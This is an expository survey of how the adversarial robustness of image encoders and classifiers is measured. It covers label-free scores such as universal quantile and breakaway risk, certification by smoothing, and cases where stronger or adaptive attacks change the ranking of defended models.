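RDI and the other attack-free scores require a classifier with a list of classes. Many image systems are instead built on an encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into a feature vector. Developers download the encoder and train a small model on top of it for each task, such as sorting products or finding similar photographs. Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022) argue in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* that such an encoder needs its own robustness score, computed from its features.

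Encoders are expensive to train, so many applications share one, and a weakness in it can spread to all of them. Petrov and Kwiatkowska therefore argue for measuring the encoder without labels or a task. Labels can be incomplete or misleading, and they belong to a single task. Robust accuracy on ImageNet therefore tests the encoder together with one list of 1,000 classes and one classifier. An attacker may need only the public encoder. To pass off a cat as a dog, they can alter the cat picture until its features resemble those of a dog picture. A private classifier that uses those features may then label the picture "dog". Petrov and Kwiatkowska call this an impersonation attack.

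*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single attack on an encoder's features can damage more than one task. The attack altered images to make their features in DINOv2, a widely used encoder, as different as possible from those of the original images, without using any downstream model. Classification accuracy fell from 96.3% to 0.1%, and the score for segmentation, which labels every pixel, fell from 81.4 to 11.6. An attack aimed only at segmentation lowered that score to 9.2 but left classification accuracy at 40.6%.

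### Attacking features instead of labels

Ordinary PGD raises a loss, and the loss needs a correct label. Petrov and Kwiatkowska replace it with a distance $d$ between feature vectors and call the result unsupervised PGD, or U-PGD. Here $f(x)$ is the feature vector of image $x$, not its label. The untargeted attack pushes the features away from where they started, and the targeted attack pulls them toward those of another image $x_j$:

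$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^t+\alpha\operatorname{sign}\nabla d(f(x^t),f(x))\right)$$

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^t-\alpha\operatorname{sign}\nabla d(f(x^t),f(x_j))\right)$$

The untargeted attack has to start from a random point near the image, because at the image itself the distance is zero and the gradient gives no useful direction.

A classifier's label either changes or doesn't, but features always move a little. A distance of 12 may be enormous for one encoder and trivial for another. Petrov and Kwiatkowska therefore compare the movement with the distances between ordinary, unmodified images. If $\hat x$ is the attacked version of $x$, the universal quantile is

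$$q=\mathbb{P}_{x',x''}\left[d(f(x'),f(x''))\le d(f(\hat x),f(x))\right]$$

This is the share of image pairs in the collection that are no farther apart than the attacked image and its original. At 100%, the attack has moved the image at least as far as the distance between the two most distant images.

Breakaway risk is the chance that a randomly chosen other image is closer to the attacked image than the original is:

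$$\mathbb{P}_{x,x'}\left[d(f(\hat x),f(x'))<d(f(\hat x),f(x))\right]$$

Nearest-neighbour accuracy is stricter. It is the share of attacked images for which no other image in the whole collection is closer than the original.

Suppose an encoder gives each image a single number, and five images have the features 0, 2, 5, 9 and 10. An attack moves the second image from 2 to 6. Four of the ten pairs are at most 4 apart, so the universal quantile is 40%. Two of the other four images, at 5 and 9, are closer to 6 than the original is, so the breakaway risk is 50%. Another attack moves the last image from 10 to 25. Its universal quantile is 100%, but its breakaway risk is 0%, because the original is still the nearest image. The two measures can therefore give opposite results when an attack moves an image far from all the others.

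The last two measures use targeted attacks on a pair of images, each toward the other. Let $D$ be the distance between the original features of the two images. Starting from the first image's original features, let $a$ be the distance to its own attacked version and $b$ the distance to the second image's attacked version. The adversarial margin is

$$\frac{b-a}{D}$$

and the overlap risk is the share of pairs for which it is negative. If the images have features 0 and 10, and the attacks move them to 3 and 6, the margin is (6 − 3)/10, or 30%. If the attacks move them to 6 and 4 instead, they have crossed, and the margin is −20%. The second image now looks more like the first than the first image's own attacked version does.

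### A certificate for features

Because an attack might miss the worst perturbation, Petrov and Kwiatkowska also use center smoothing, which Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, developed to extend randomized smoothing from class labels to any output with a distance. It works as follows:

1. Encode many noisy copies of the image.
2. Find the smallest ball that contains at least half of the resulting vectors, and use its centre as the new, smoothed feature vector.
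3. Find a radius $R$ such that the ball of that radius around this centre would still contain more than half of the vectors after any permitted perturbation. The smoothed vector can then move by at most $2R$.

After the perturbation, the new smallest ball has a radius of at most $R$ and contains at least half of the vectors. The old ball of radius $R$ contains more than half of the same vectors, so the two balls share a point. That point is within $R$ of both centres, so the centres are at most $2R$ apart.

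The exact smallest ball can be too slow to compute, so Kumar and Goldstein use the noisy output with the smallest median distance to the others. This weakens the guarantee to $3R$. If the perturbation is as large as the noise level σ, the ball of radius $R$ must contain about 84% of the original noisy vectors, plus a small allowance for sampling error. If $R$ is 2, the smoothed vector can move by at most 6. As with other smoothing methods, the guarantee covers only the smoothed encoder. Petrov and Kwiatkowska express certified radii as universal quantiles so that encoders can be compared.

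### No encoder wins on every measure

Petrov and Kwiatkowska's main benchmark compares seven ResNet50 encoders. Six learned without labels, and the seventh is an ordinary supervised model whose classification layer they ignore. They attacked the encoders on 1,000 images from PASS, a collection of photographs without people, and the results below use an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. To check that the features were useful, they also trained a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on each encoder's fixed features and measured its accuracy on ImageNet.

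| Encoder | Probe accuracy | Universal quantile, 5 steps | Breakaway risk | Overlap risk | Median margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixPro | 58% | 14.35% | 0.190% | 39.65% | 4.08% |
| AMDIM | 62% | 81.30% | 0.414% | 34.30% | 2.72% |
| SimCLR | 67% | 43.65% | 0.039% | 45.61% | 1.23% |
| SimSiam | 63% | 72.55% | 0.146% | 40.72% | 1.60% |
| MOCO with non-semantic negatives | 50% | 46.80% | 0.211% | 93.46% | −27.18% |
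| MOCOv2 | 67% | 65.10% | 0.254% | 91.80% | −16.50% |
| Supervised ResNet50 | 74% | 98.70% | 0.120% | 92.48% | −18.57% |

Higher is better for probe accuracy and margin, and lower is better for the rest. AMDIM has the lowest overlap risk but the highest breakaway risk, more than ten times SimCLR's. PixPro has the best universal quantile and margin. Petrov and Kwiatkowska conclude that no model is clearly the most robust and recommend reporting several measures.

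Some of this disagreement may come from the attacks, which used 5 steps for this universal quantile, 25 for breakaway risk and 10 for overlap risk. Among the six label-free encoders, SimCLR has the second-best universal quantile after 5 steps and the worst after 10. After 50 steps, all seven encoders score 99.90%, so the measure can't rank them. Breakaway risks below half a percent can occur alongside such high quantiles, as in the example of the image at 25. The attacks seem to push features into regions with few other images.

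### MOCOv2 after adversarial training

Petrov and Kwiatkowska then trained MOCOv2 for ten more rounds on attacked images. They made three versions, one each with targeted U-PGD, untargeted U-PGD and an attack on MOCOv2's own training loss.

| Measure | Original | Targeted | Untargeted | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 67.4% | 60.2% | 59.9% | 57.2% |
| Universal quantile, 50 steps | 99.90% | 75.35% | 30.35% | 3.40% |
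| Breakaway risk | 0.254% | 0.049% | 0.001% | 0.000% |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | 0.0% | 17.0% | 35.6% | 64.4% |
| Overlap risk | 91.80% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Median margin | −16.50% | 61.54% | 67.50% | 76.00% |
| Impersonation success, 3 steps | 34.20% | 18.91% | 15.67% | 15.20% |
| Impersonation success, 50 steps | 76.43% | 76.22% | 71.79% | 71.89% |

The improvement is large on every label-free measure, but probe accuracy falls by 7 to 10 points. For a smoothed classifier built on the features, certified accuracy was up to three times as high as before. Petrov and Kwiatkowska state that even the worst of the three versions beats the best standard encoder on every label-free measure. Their table has an exception, since the targeted version's breakaway risk of 0.049% is higher than SimCLR's 0.039%.

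The impersonation results are less encouraging. These attacks tried to make cats pass for dogs and dogs for cats, and they succeeded if they fooled a linear probe that the attacker hadn't used. Adversarial training roughly halved the success rate of 3-step attacks but hardly changed that of 50-step attacks. Impersonation was possible even when the overlap risk was zero. The overlap test used only 10 small steps, and an image can cross a classifier's boundary long before its features reach the target's.

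On MOCOv3, a newer transformer-based encoder, the same training lowered overlap risk from 62.8% to between 4.4% and 9.6% but raised breakaway risk from 0.230% to between 0.285% and 0.406%. Although overlap risk is conceptually the measure closest to impersonation, it fell while impersonation success after 10 steps rose from 52.4% to at least 75.1%. Petrov and Kwiatkowska suggest that the learning rate may have been too low for the training to work fully.

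### An encoder that gives every image the same vector

A robustness measure for encoders should not reward an encoder for ignoring its input. Suppose $f$ maps every image to the same vector, so that every distance is zero. Breakaway risk and overlap risk both require one distance to be strictly smaller than another, so both are 0%, the best possible score. Nearest-neighbour accuracy is 100%, since no other image is strictly closer than the original. The adversarial margin is 0/0, which is undefined.

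The universal quantile does expose the collapse. It counts pairs whose distance is less than or equal to the distance the attack caused. In a collapsed encoder both distances are always zero, so every pair counts and the score is 100%, the worst possible. This depends entirely on the "or equal to", because with a strict inequality the useless encoder would score 0%.

A less extreme case, an "encoder" that simply returns the image's colour values, also scores well on the universal quantile. If two photographs differ by 0.3 in every value, an attack with a budget of 0.05 can move one only a sixth of the way to the other. The adversarial margin is (0.25 − 0.05)/0.3, or 67%, about the same as for the adversarially trained versions of MOCOv2. In a collection of photographs this different from one another, the universal quantile and breakaway risk would be close to zero. The features are highly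 robust, but the encoder does nothing to recognise what is in the image.

The scores therefore need to be reported with a measure of usefulness. Petrov and Kwiatkowska recommend probe accuracy on normal images and on images without their finest detail. *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (2025) likewise defines a robust feature as one that helps predict the label and stays stable under attack. A label-free check can at least detect collapse. *SADL* (2026), a study of collapsing encoders, reports the effective rank of the features, which is roughly the number of directions in which they vary. But raw colour values also vary in many directions, so a high effective rank doesn't prove that features are useful. Showing that requires probe accuracy, preferably on several tasks, and measuring probe accuracy requires labels.

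### A bound for any task

Nguyen, Lim and Torr (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning*, give a mathematical reason to consider stability and usefulness together. Their encoder turns each image into a normal distribution over feature vectors, written $p(z|x)$, instead of a single vector. They measure how much an attack changes this distribution with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For any downstream task, they prove that

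$$L_{\text{attacked}}\le L_{\text{clean}}+\frac{M}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\hat x}\mathrm{KL}\left(p(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|\hat x)\right)\right]}$$

The two losses are the downstream model's average losses with and without an attack, and $M$ is the largest loss it can have on any image. If $M$ is 3 and the average worst-case divergence is 0.02, an attack can add at most 0.3 to the loss. The quantity under the square root involves no labels, so Nguyen and colleagues use it as a regularizer when training the encoder. This quantity is zero for the collapsed encoder, so the bound correctly implies that attacks add nothing to the loss, even though the clean loss is very high.

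They chose the KL divergence because an encoder can cheat on a plain distance by making all its feature vectors shorter. The next layer can undo this with larger weights, and nothing has become more robust. (The universal quantile avoids the problem in another way, since shrinking every vector shrinks the distances between ordinary images too.)

On CIFAR-10, their encoder reached 42.56% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. RoCL, the label-free training method from *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020), reached 40.27%, and ordinary adversarial training with labels reached 44.50%. The advantage of learning without labels was much clearer when only 1,000 labelled images were available, with their encoder at 37.56%, RoCL at 34.44% and ordinary adversarial training at 15.26%.

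The bound is limited as a measure because it assumes that the downstream task uses the same kind of images as the encoder's test, and because PGD can only estimate the worst divergence from below. $M$ also has to grow with the number of classes. If $M$ is 3, the model must give every class a probability of at least about 5%, which is possible with ten classes but not with 1,000.

Nguyen and colleagues also warn against reducing the divergence too far. The limit that Risse and colleagues described for classifiers applies to encoders too. If two images from different classes are less than 2ε apart, an encoder whose features don't change under any permitted perturbation must give both images the same features.

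### Label-free measures from 2026

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify the cosine similarity between the features of an image before and after an attack. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They encode noisy copies of the image, average the copies' cosine similarity to the clean features and rescale the average to run from 0 to 1. If the result is $S$, then for any ℓ2 perturbation of size ε,

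$$\text{cosine similarity}\ge 2\,\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(S)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)-1$$

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations back into a probability. With an average similarity of 0.9, $S$ is 0.95. If σ is 0.5 and ε is 0.25, the similarity after an attack is at least 0.75.

Xia and colleagues count an image as protected if its similarity stays above 0.5. With an added noise-removal module, they certified 56.4% of images for the encoder SigLIP 2 and 37.2% for CLIP at a budget of 0.5. Under an APGD attack at a budget of 4, 58.2% of images stayed protected for CLIP and 45.8% for SigLIP 2. The two results rank the encoders in opposite orders, though they are compatible because the budgets differ. Changing the attack made an even larger difference. At a budget of 8, 79.8% of CLIP's images stayed protected under PGD, but only 5.4% did under APGD.

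An encoder that always returns the same vector has a cosine similarity of 1 under every attack, so this certificate also needs a usefulness score. Cosine similarity can be misleadingly high when all of an encoder's vectors share a large common part. In Petrov and Kwiatkowska's results for an encoder called MAE, five steps of a targeted attack left images at 80.6% of their original distance from the target, but their cosine similarity to the target was already 0.99. To remove this common part, Pulfer and colleagues subtract the average feature vector before computing the similarity.

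*Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) uses two measures similar to the universal quantile and nearest-neighbour accuracy. The first is the average distance that an attack moves the features, divided by the median distance between clean images. The second is how often the original image is among the attacked image's ten nearest neighbours. The paper computes both in a three-dimensional map of the features for 48 small networks that classify handwritten digits. It reports that accuracy and feature stability can rank defences in opposite ways, with the network trained on the paper's ℓ∞ attack ranking first by accuracy and last by stability.

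However, the accuracy ranking came from testing each network only on the attack it had trained against, and the ℓ∞ attack was by far the weakest. It gave the full budget only to the pixel with the steepest gradient and changed the others in proportion to their gradients. Under FGSM at a budget of 16/255, the FGSM-trained network had 72.1% accuracy and the ℓ∞-trained one had 53.1%. Even under the ℓ∞ attack, the FGSM-trained network was more accurate, by 86.6% to 82.1%. When every network faces the same attack at this budget, accuracy also ranks the ℓ∞-trained network last among the three defences, so the apparent conflict came from using unequal attacks.

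### What the scores still depend on

A measure that doesn't use labels still depends on the attack. Petrov and Kwiatkowska measured breakaway risk with 25 steps of 0.001, so a colour value could move at most 0.025 from its random starting point, although the permitted range is up to 0.1 wide. PixPro's universal quantile after 10 steps is direct evidence that such attacks were too short. It fell from 85.60% to 77.50% when the budget doubled from 0.05 to 0.10. The larger budget permits every perturbation that the smaller one does, so the true worst case can't have become milder.

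We also have to choose how to measure the distance between features, and this choice can change the ranking. After five steps of a targeted attack at a budget of 0.05, the same attacked images rank AMDIM first of the seven standard encoders if we measure the remaining distance to the target in ℓ2, and last if we measure it in ℓ∞.

The results also depend on the sample of images. Two dog pictures usually have more similar features than two random photographs, so the same movement gives a higher universal quantile in a collection of dogs. The size of the collection affects nearest-neighbour accuracy, because adding images can only lower it, without any change to the encoder. With MOCOv2's breakaway risk of 0.254%, an average of about 2.5 other images are closer than the original when there are 1,000 others, and 254 are closer when there are 100,000.

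All these measures also assume that a perturbed image keeps its meaning. Petrov and Kwiatkowska argue that an image should always be closer to its own perturbed version than to any other image, because the two look the same. But their smaller budget is about 13/255, more than three times what RobustBench allows on ImageNet, and they report that some perturbations that fooled the adversarially trained versions of MOCOv2 resembled features of the target animal. An encoder should respond to changes like these. Whether a small change matters can also depend on the task. A faint line may not matter in a holiday photograph but may show a crack in a machine part, so choosing a budget means assuming something about how people will use the encoder.

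Finally, the scores describe an encoder that stays fixed. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) reports that self-supervised encoders were generally more robust than a supervised one when only a linear classifier was trained on top, but that fine-tuning, which also changes the encoder, narrowed the gap considerably. Pulfer and colleagues tested images they had made to attack the original DINOv2. Accuracy on these images was 0.2% with the original encoder, 10.4% after light fine-tuning and 92.4% after full fine-tuning. A weakness in a public encoder therefore need not carry over unchanged to every system built from it, although the last figure doesn't prove that the fine-tuned network is robust, because the images weren't made to attack that network.

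## Whether a different attack changes the order of models

The robustness score of a classifier or encoder depends on how well the attack searches. If a better attack lowered every model's score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same even though the old scores were too high. We therefore need to know whether better attacks, using the same norm and budget, lower some models' scores more than others.

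Let $r$ be a model's true robust accuracy and $m$ the accuracy that remains after an attack. The difference $g=m-r$ is the share of images for which an adversarial example exists but the attack missed it. For models A and B,

$$m_A-m_B=(r_A-r_B)+(g_A-g_B)$$

B can therefore be more robust than A despite its lower score, if the attack missed many more adversarial examples on A. A better attack leaves the ranking unchanged if $g$ is about the same for every model. But attacks follow a loss and its gradient, and some defences distort one or the other, so $g$ can differ between models. In one of many such cases, AutoAttack's 2020 re-evaluation moved adversarial interpolation training from first place to far behind other defences.

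### Defences that misled the attack

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking caused by the design of the defence. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

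Thermometer encoding turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in the colour usually leaves the row unchanged, which makes the gradient zero. To attack it, Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding forwards but used a smooth approximation to compute gradients. The same method cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, which cleans up an image before classifying it, from 46% to 9%. Another defence randomly resizes and pads each image, so a gradient computed for one random draw is misleading for the next. Averaging the gradient over many draws cut the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

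Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network was one of the two defences without obfuscated gradients, and its accuracy under attack was 47%. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, which the new attack reduced to 30%. Adding the encoding therefore lowered robust accuracy by 17 points, although the reported figure had suggested a gain of 33. Athalye and colleagues explain that the combined network was trained against a weak attack, so it never learned to resist the perturbations that a stronger one finds.

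Yu, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness*, found the same kind of reversal with two other defences. Defensive distillation trains a network on the softened output probabilities of another network, and gradient inhibition suppresses the gradient more directly. Both make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, much like multiplying all the logits by 1,000. The C&W loss compares the logits themselves, so it still gives the attack a direction. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the accuracies were:

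| Training | FGSM | PGD, 30 steps | C&W loss, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Defensive distillation | 72.6% | 72.3% | 0.0% |
| Gradient inhibition | 79.8% | 79.7% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training | 55.7% | 39.6% | 38.7% |

Adversarial training ranks third under PGD, more than 30 points behind distillation, but it is the only one of the three defences that provides any robustness under the C&W loss.

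By 2020, nearly all new defences came with a test against adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, took 13 defences from three leading conferences and circumvented every one. The creators of 12 of them acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply. Four of the results, all for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, are:

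| Defence | Budget | Original figure | After a suited attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |

Error-correcting codes and mixup inference both had 57% robust accuracy at almost the same perturbation budget, but new attacks left them about 39 points apart, with mixup inference ahead. Mixup inference did well only because it is built on an adversarially trained network, which scores 42.5% without it. The new attack reduced its apparent gain over that network from 14.5 points to 1.4.

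Some of these attacks were simple. For the ensemble, Tramèr and colleagues first tripled the step size of the original PGD attack, which lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running the attack for 50 steps lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Adding three random restarts lowered it to 7%. They then switched to a different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back toward the original, and this removed the remaining few points of accuracy.

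k-Winners-Take-All needed more thought. It keeps only the largest responses in each layer, so the loss jumps about as the image changes and the gradient at any one point says little about the surroundings. The attack averaged gradients over 20,000 random points near the image. As with thermometer encoding, the defence had made adversarial training worse.

These studies show that a ranking can be badly wrong, but not how often this happens. Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that illustrated different ideas, and a standard attack is more likely to fail against a defence based on an unusual idea.

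### A rank correlation of 0.64

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured the accuracy of 326 ImageNet models under FGSM and under 10-step PGD at 8/255. They divided both figures by the model's clean accuracy and combined them with a geometric mean (the square root of their product). Then they repeated the measurement with AutoAttack. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.64, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. If the rankings are related as those of two jointly normal variables would be, about 27% of model pairs change order.

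Hesse and colleagues call this correlation "fairly high", but the averages for groups of models show where the rankings differ. Nineteen networks trained for 600 rounds with a recipe called A1, which involves no adversarial training, averaged 0.47 under FGSM and PGD, close to the 0.52 of eleven adversarially trained networks. Under AutoAttack, the A1 networks averaged 0.05 and the adversarially trained networks 0.68. Similarly, pre-training without labels seemed to raise robustness from 0.16 to 0.24 under FGSM and PGD, but models with and without it both scored 0.07 under AutoAttack.

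The rise from 0.52 to 0.68 probably comes from a difference in budgets, because a stronger attack at the same budget should lower a score. RobustBench's leading ImageNet network keeps about 76% of its clean accuracy at 4/255, so an average of 68% would make sense if AutoAttack ran at that budget. In that case, the 0.64 correlation reflects a change of budget as well as a change of attack. Most of the 326 models also had no defence. Their average score under AutoAttack was only 0.04, and the order of models that all score close to zero means little. The correlation is therefore good evidence against using FGSM and short PGD runs to rank a mixed collection of models, but weak evidence about how the order of serious defences would change.

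### Dummy classes

Even AutoAttack can put models in the wrong order. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a recent kind of defence that gives a network two outputs per class. A network for ten classes then has 20 logits, including one for "cat" and one for "dummy cat". During training, it learns to assign ordinary cat pictures to "cat" and attacked ones to "dummy cat". The system reports "cat" in both cases.

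An ordinary attack tries to push the logit of the correct class below the highest other logit. On this network, the easiest way to do that is to raise "dummy cat", since training has made it the natural destination for attacked cat pictures. Suppose an attack leaves the logits at 3 for "cat", 7 for "dummy cat", 4 for "dog" and 2 for "dummy dog". "Cat" is no longer on top, so the attack has reached its goal, yet the final label is still correct and the image counts as robust. With $K$ real classes, and $y+K$ as the dummy of class $y$, a real success requires

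$$\max(z_y,\,z_{y+K})<\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}}z_i$$

In the example, the left side is 7 and the right side is 4, so the attack still has to close a gap of 3. More steps may not help, because the attack's loss rewards leaving "cat" and doesn't penalise landing in "dummy cat".

DAWA attacks both outputs at once. It gives the loss for the true class a weight of α and the loss for its dummy a weight of 1 − α, where

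$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y-z_{y+K})}}$$

and $c$ is a constant that controls how sharply the weight shifts. With $c=1$, the example gives an α of about 0.02, so 98% of the weight goes to pushing the image out of "dummy cat". If "cat" came back on top, the weight would shift back.

The table shows three networks that combine dummy classes with different versions of adversarial training, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The DAWA column uses the longer version of the attack, which takes 1,000 steps and also targets specific wrong classes.

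| Training, with dummy classes | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | DAWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.81% | 62.71% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| Consistency | 89.51% | 63.80% | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| MART | 80.65% | 57.81% | 50.18% | 39.83% |

DAWA reverses the order of the three networks under AutoAttack. The PGD-trained network was 8.43 points more accurate than the MART network under AutoAttack, but its accuracy fell by 29.09 points when DAWA was used instead, while MART's fell by 10.35. All three networks scored above the older network by Mądry and colleagues (44.04%) under AutoAttack, and all three score below it under DAWA. DAWA reduced the PGD-trained network's accuracy more in three steps than AutoAttack did in 4,900.

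On CIFAR-100, DAWA lowered the three scores by 10 to 15 points, but their order stayed the same. So large errors in the scores don't always change the ranking.

RobustBench's entry rules do not appear to exclude such a network, because it has usable gradients, always gives the same answer for the same input and runs no optimisation of its own. The automatic warning may not be triggered either, because Square Attack optimises the same unsuitable objective, although it uses no gradients.

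### Why ordinary adversarial training is different

For networks with plain adversarial training and no extra parts, strong attacks agree closely. Yu, Qin and colleagues tested three on CIFAR-10:

| Network | PGD, 30 steps | C&W loss, 30 steps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 44.3% | 43.1% | 1.2 |
| ConvNet | 39.6% | 38.7% | 0.9 |
| DenseNet | 39.1% | 38.8% | 0.3 |

ResNet18 leads comfortably under both attacks. ConvNet and DenseNet swap places, but they were practically tied to begin with.

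A likely reason is that adversarial training changes a network's weights without adding anything that blocks the gradient. Yu, Qin and colleagues plotted how the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class changes around an image. The plots showed sharp peaks and cliffs for ordinary networks, but a broad, flat plateau for adversarially trained ones. A smooth surface is easy to search, so different attacks tend to reach about the same result.

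Evidence from a longer period supports the same conclusion. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the robustness claims for either adversarially trained network in their study. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as empirically robust, though it says the method scales poorly and doesn't carry over to other threat models. Later attacks have barely lowered most of the AutoAttack scores on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list.

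*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) offers evidence for both sides. It presents a program that builds an attack for each defence from parts of earlier adaptive attacks. On ten of 24 defences, the program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the other 14 it did about as well or better. This casts some doubt on the claim by Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but the program only recombines known techniques, and a defence that uses a new trick may need a new attack technique.

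Adversarial training does not guarantee that a model's robust accuracy will hold up under a different attack. In the 2019 experiments, an adversarially trained ImageNet network had 45.7% accuracy under PGD at 16/255 and only 12.5% under the C&W loss. Adversarial interpolation, also a form of adversarial training, was the worst case among the leaders in AutoAttack's re-evaluation. I would trust the order of two adversarially trained networks whose accuracy under AutoAttack differs by five points, unless one of them had an unusual loss, layer or output that nobody had attacked specifically.

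(That "unless" covers a lot of published defences, since a new part is usually what the paper is about.)

### Checking whether an attack failed

An attack that fails often leaves traces. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none.
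- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't succeed on every image.
- Raising the budget doesn't raise the success rate.

In the paper that introduced thermometer encoding, the black-box attack was stronger than the white-box attack, a sign that the white-box attack was missing adversarial examples. Perturbations built on a different network lowered the model's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack lowered it only to 80%.

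Testing at rising budgets takes little compute, and at a large enough budget we know in advance how high robust accuracy can be. An attacker who can change every colour value by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. The classifier must then give every picture the same label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy can't be above 10%. The paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% at that budget. It presented the fall in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence that gradients were not masked, but an accuracy above 10% proves that the attack was failing.

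Passing these checks proves little. Distillation passes the single-step check in the table above because PGD reduced its accuracy slightly more than FGSM did (to 72.3%, against 72.6%). Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had come to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although some defences obfuscate gradients without showing these signs. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the signs might not cover every case.

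Another approach is to watch the attack while it runs. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, define six automatically computable indicators, each linked to a way the search can go wrong, such as a vanishing gradient, and to a fix. They tested the indicators on more than 15 models in three application areas. Simple software faults also matter. Cinà and colleagues note that many attack libraries return the perturbation from the last step, even if an earlier step found a better one.

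Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, go further and plant adversarial examples for the attack to find. For each test image, the procedure is:

1. Create random variations of the image, some well inside the perturbation budget and some exactly at its limit.
2. Keep all of the network except its last layer, and train a new last layer to tell the inner variations from the outer ones. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
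3. Run the original attack on this new two-class network, with its original settings. Every outer variation is an adversarial example by construction, so at least one exists.
4. Try about as many random perturbations as the attack used steps, to see how easy the task was.

An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images and clearly beats the random search. If it can't find an adversarial example we know exists, we can't conclude anything from its failure on the real network.

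Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences whose original evaluations had all been too weak, and it detected the weakness in 11. For one of them, the attack found a planted example only 4% of the time, because a bug let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Fixing the bug and increasing the attack's steps from 20 to 75 raised the test score to 100% and lowered the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

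The test missed two flawed evaluations. In one, the attack worked but was given the network's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes turned a wrong prediction into a correct one. The planted task can't reveal this error because its predicted label is always correct. In the other, the task was too easy, since random search succeeded more than 75% of the time. Testers can make the task harder by placing the boundary closer to the outer variations. On one defence, PGD had reduced accuracy to 32.32%, APGD to 8.16% and FAB to 0.71%. On a harder task, PGD and APGD failed more often, while FAB still found every planted example.

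The test would need some care with dummy classes. The standard version replaces the last layer, which contains the dummy outputs, so AutoAttack might pass on a network that no longer has the problem. Zimmermann and colleagues say the replacement should use the same type of mechanism as the original, which here would mean giving the two new classes their own dummies.

To rank models by robust accuracy, the attack has to pass checks of its strength on every model, because an attack that passes on model A may still miss many adversarial examples on model B.

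### How many images a ranking needs

Even a perfect attack measures robust accuracy on a sample of images, and another sample would give a slightly different figure. If a model's score on $n$ images is $p$, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A robust accuracy of 68% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.5 points (the square root of 0.68 × 0.32/1,000), so its 95% interval runs from roughly 65% to 71%. In the comparison by Scionis and colleagues, two CIFAR-10 models had 67.9% and 67.8% on 1,000 images, a difference of one image, which is too small to rank them. If each model were tested on its own random sample, a gap of 0.1 points would reach two standard errors only with about 1.7 million images per model.

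Models on the same list usually face the same images, however, and then we can do better. An image that both models get right, or both get wrong, doesn't help to tell them apart. Let $b$ be the number of images that only A classifies correctly under attack, and $c$ the number that only B does. The gap is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose model A has 68% robust accuracy and model B has 66% on the same 1,000 images. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the gap is 2.1 points, so a 2-point lead could easily be chance. But suppose exactly one model is right on 60 of the images, A on 40 and B on 20, and the models agree on the rest. The standard error is then 0.77 points. If the models were equally robust, each of the 60 images would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen just over 1%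 of the time.

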